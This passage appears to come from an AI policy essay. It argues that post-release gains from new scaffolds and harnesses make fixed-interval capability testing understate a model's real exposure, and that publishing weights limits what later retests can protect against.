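A good measure of dose captures all of the exposure, but gains after release prevent this. The recorded figure can be right on the day of the test and too low six months later, even though nobody has done any more training. Similarly, if a patient in a drug trial started taking a second medicine that made the first one stronger, the recorded milligrams would still be correct but would no longer describe the patient's exposure.

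Retesting a model updates the estimate of its capabilities, but a fixed interval like Anthropic's six months works well only if gains arrive smoothly. Many of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were each equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 5x on the tasks they suited, whereas Anthropic informally estimated a gain of about 1.7x over half a year. If such an enhancement appeared the day after a test, it would go unexamined for six months under a fixed schedule.

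New scaffolds can also be ready almost as soon as a model comes out. Land developed his method on earlier models in the autumn of 2025, then assembled the final system with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in December. Developers should therefore retest a model at fixed dates, when a much better scaffold appears (as Goemans and colleagues propose), and when they finish a stronger model that could write scaffolds for the old one.

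The repeated tests serve two purposes, which need different harnesses. To measure how much a model improves on the previous one, a developer should test both with the same harness, as ARC Prize does with its Standard one. To measure how much exposure a model now brings, the developer should use the best harness anyone has built. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result.

Even comparing models in one shared harness can mislead. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 model-harness combinations in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites another study, of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the scores shifted but the ranking stayed stable. A developer could check a step with a second harness before relying on it.

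How a developer released a model determines whether a new test result can still protect anyone. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can restrict some uses or withdraw the model, and it may notice a dangerous scaffold before the next test by watching what customers do. If the weights are public, people can keep running the model with the new scaffold whatever the test finds. The full headroom therefore has to be in place before the weights are released, and a later test can only help the developer make decisions about its next model.
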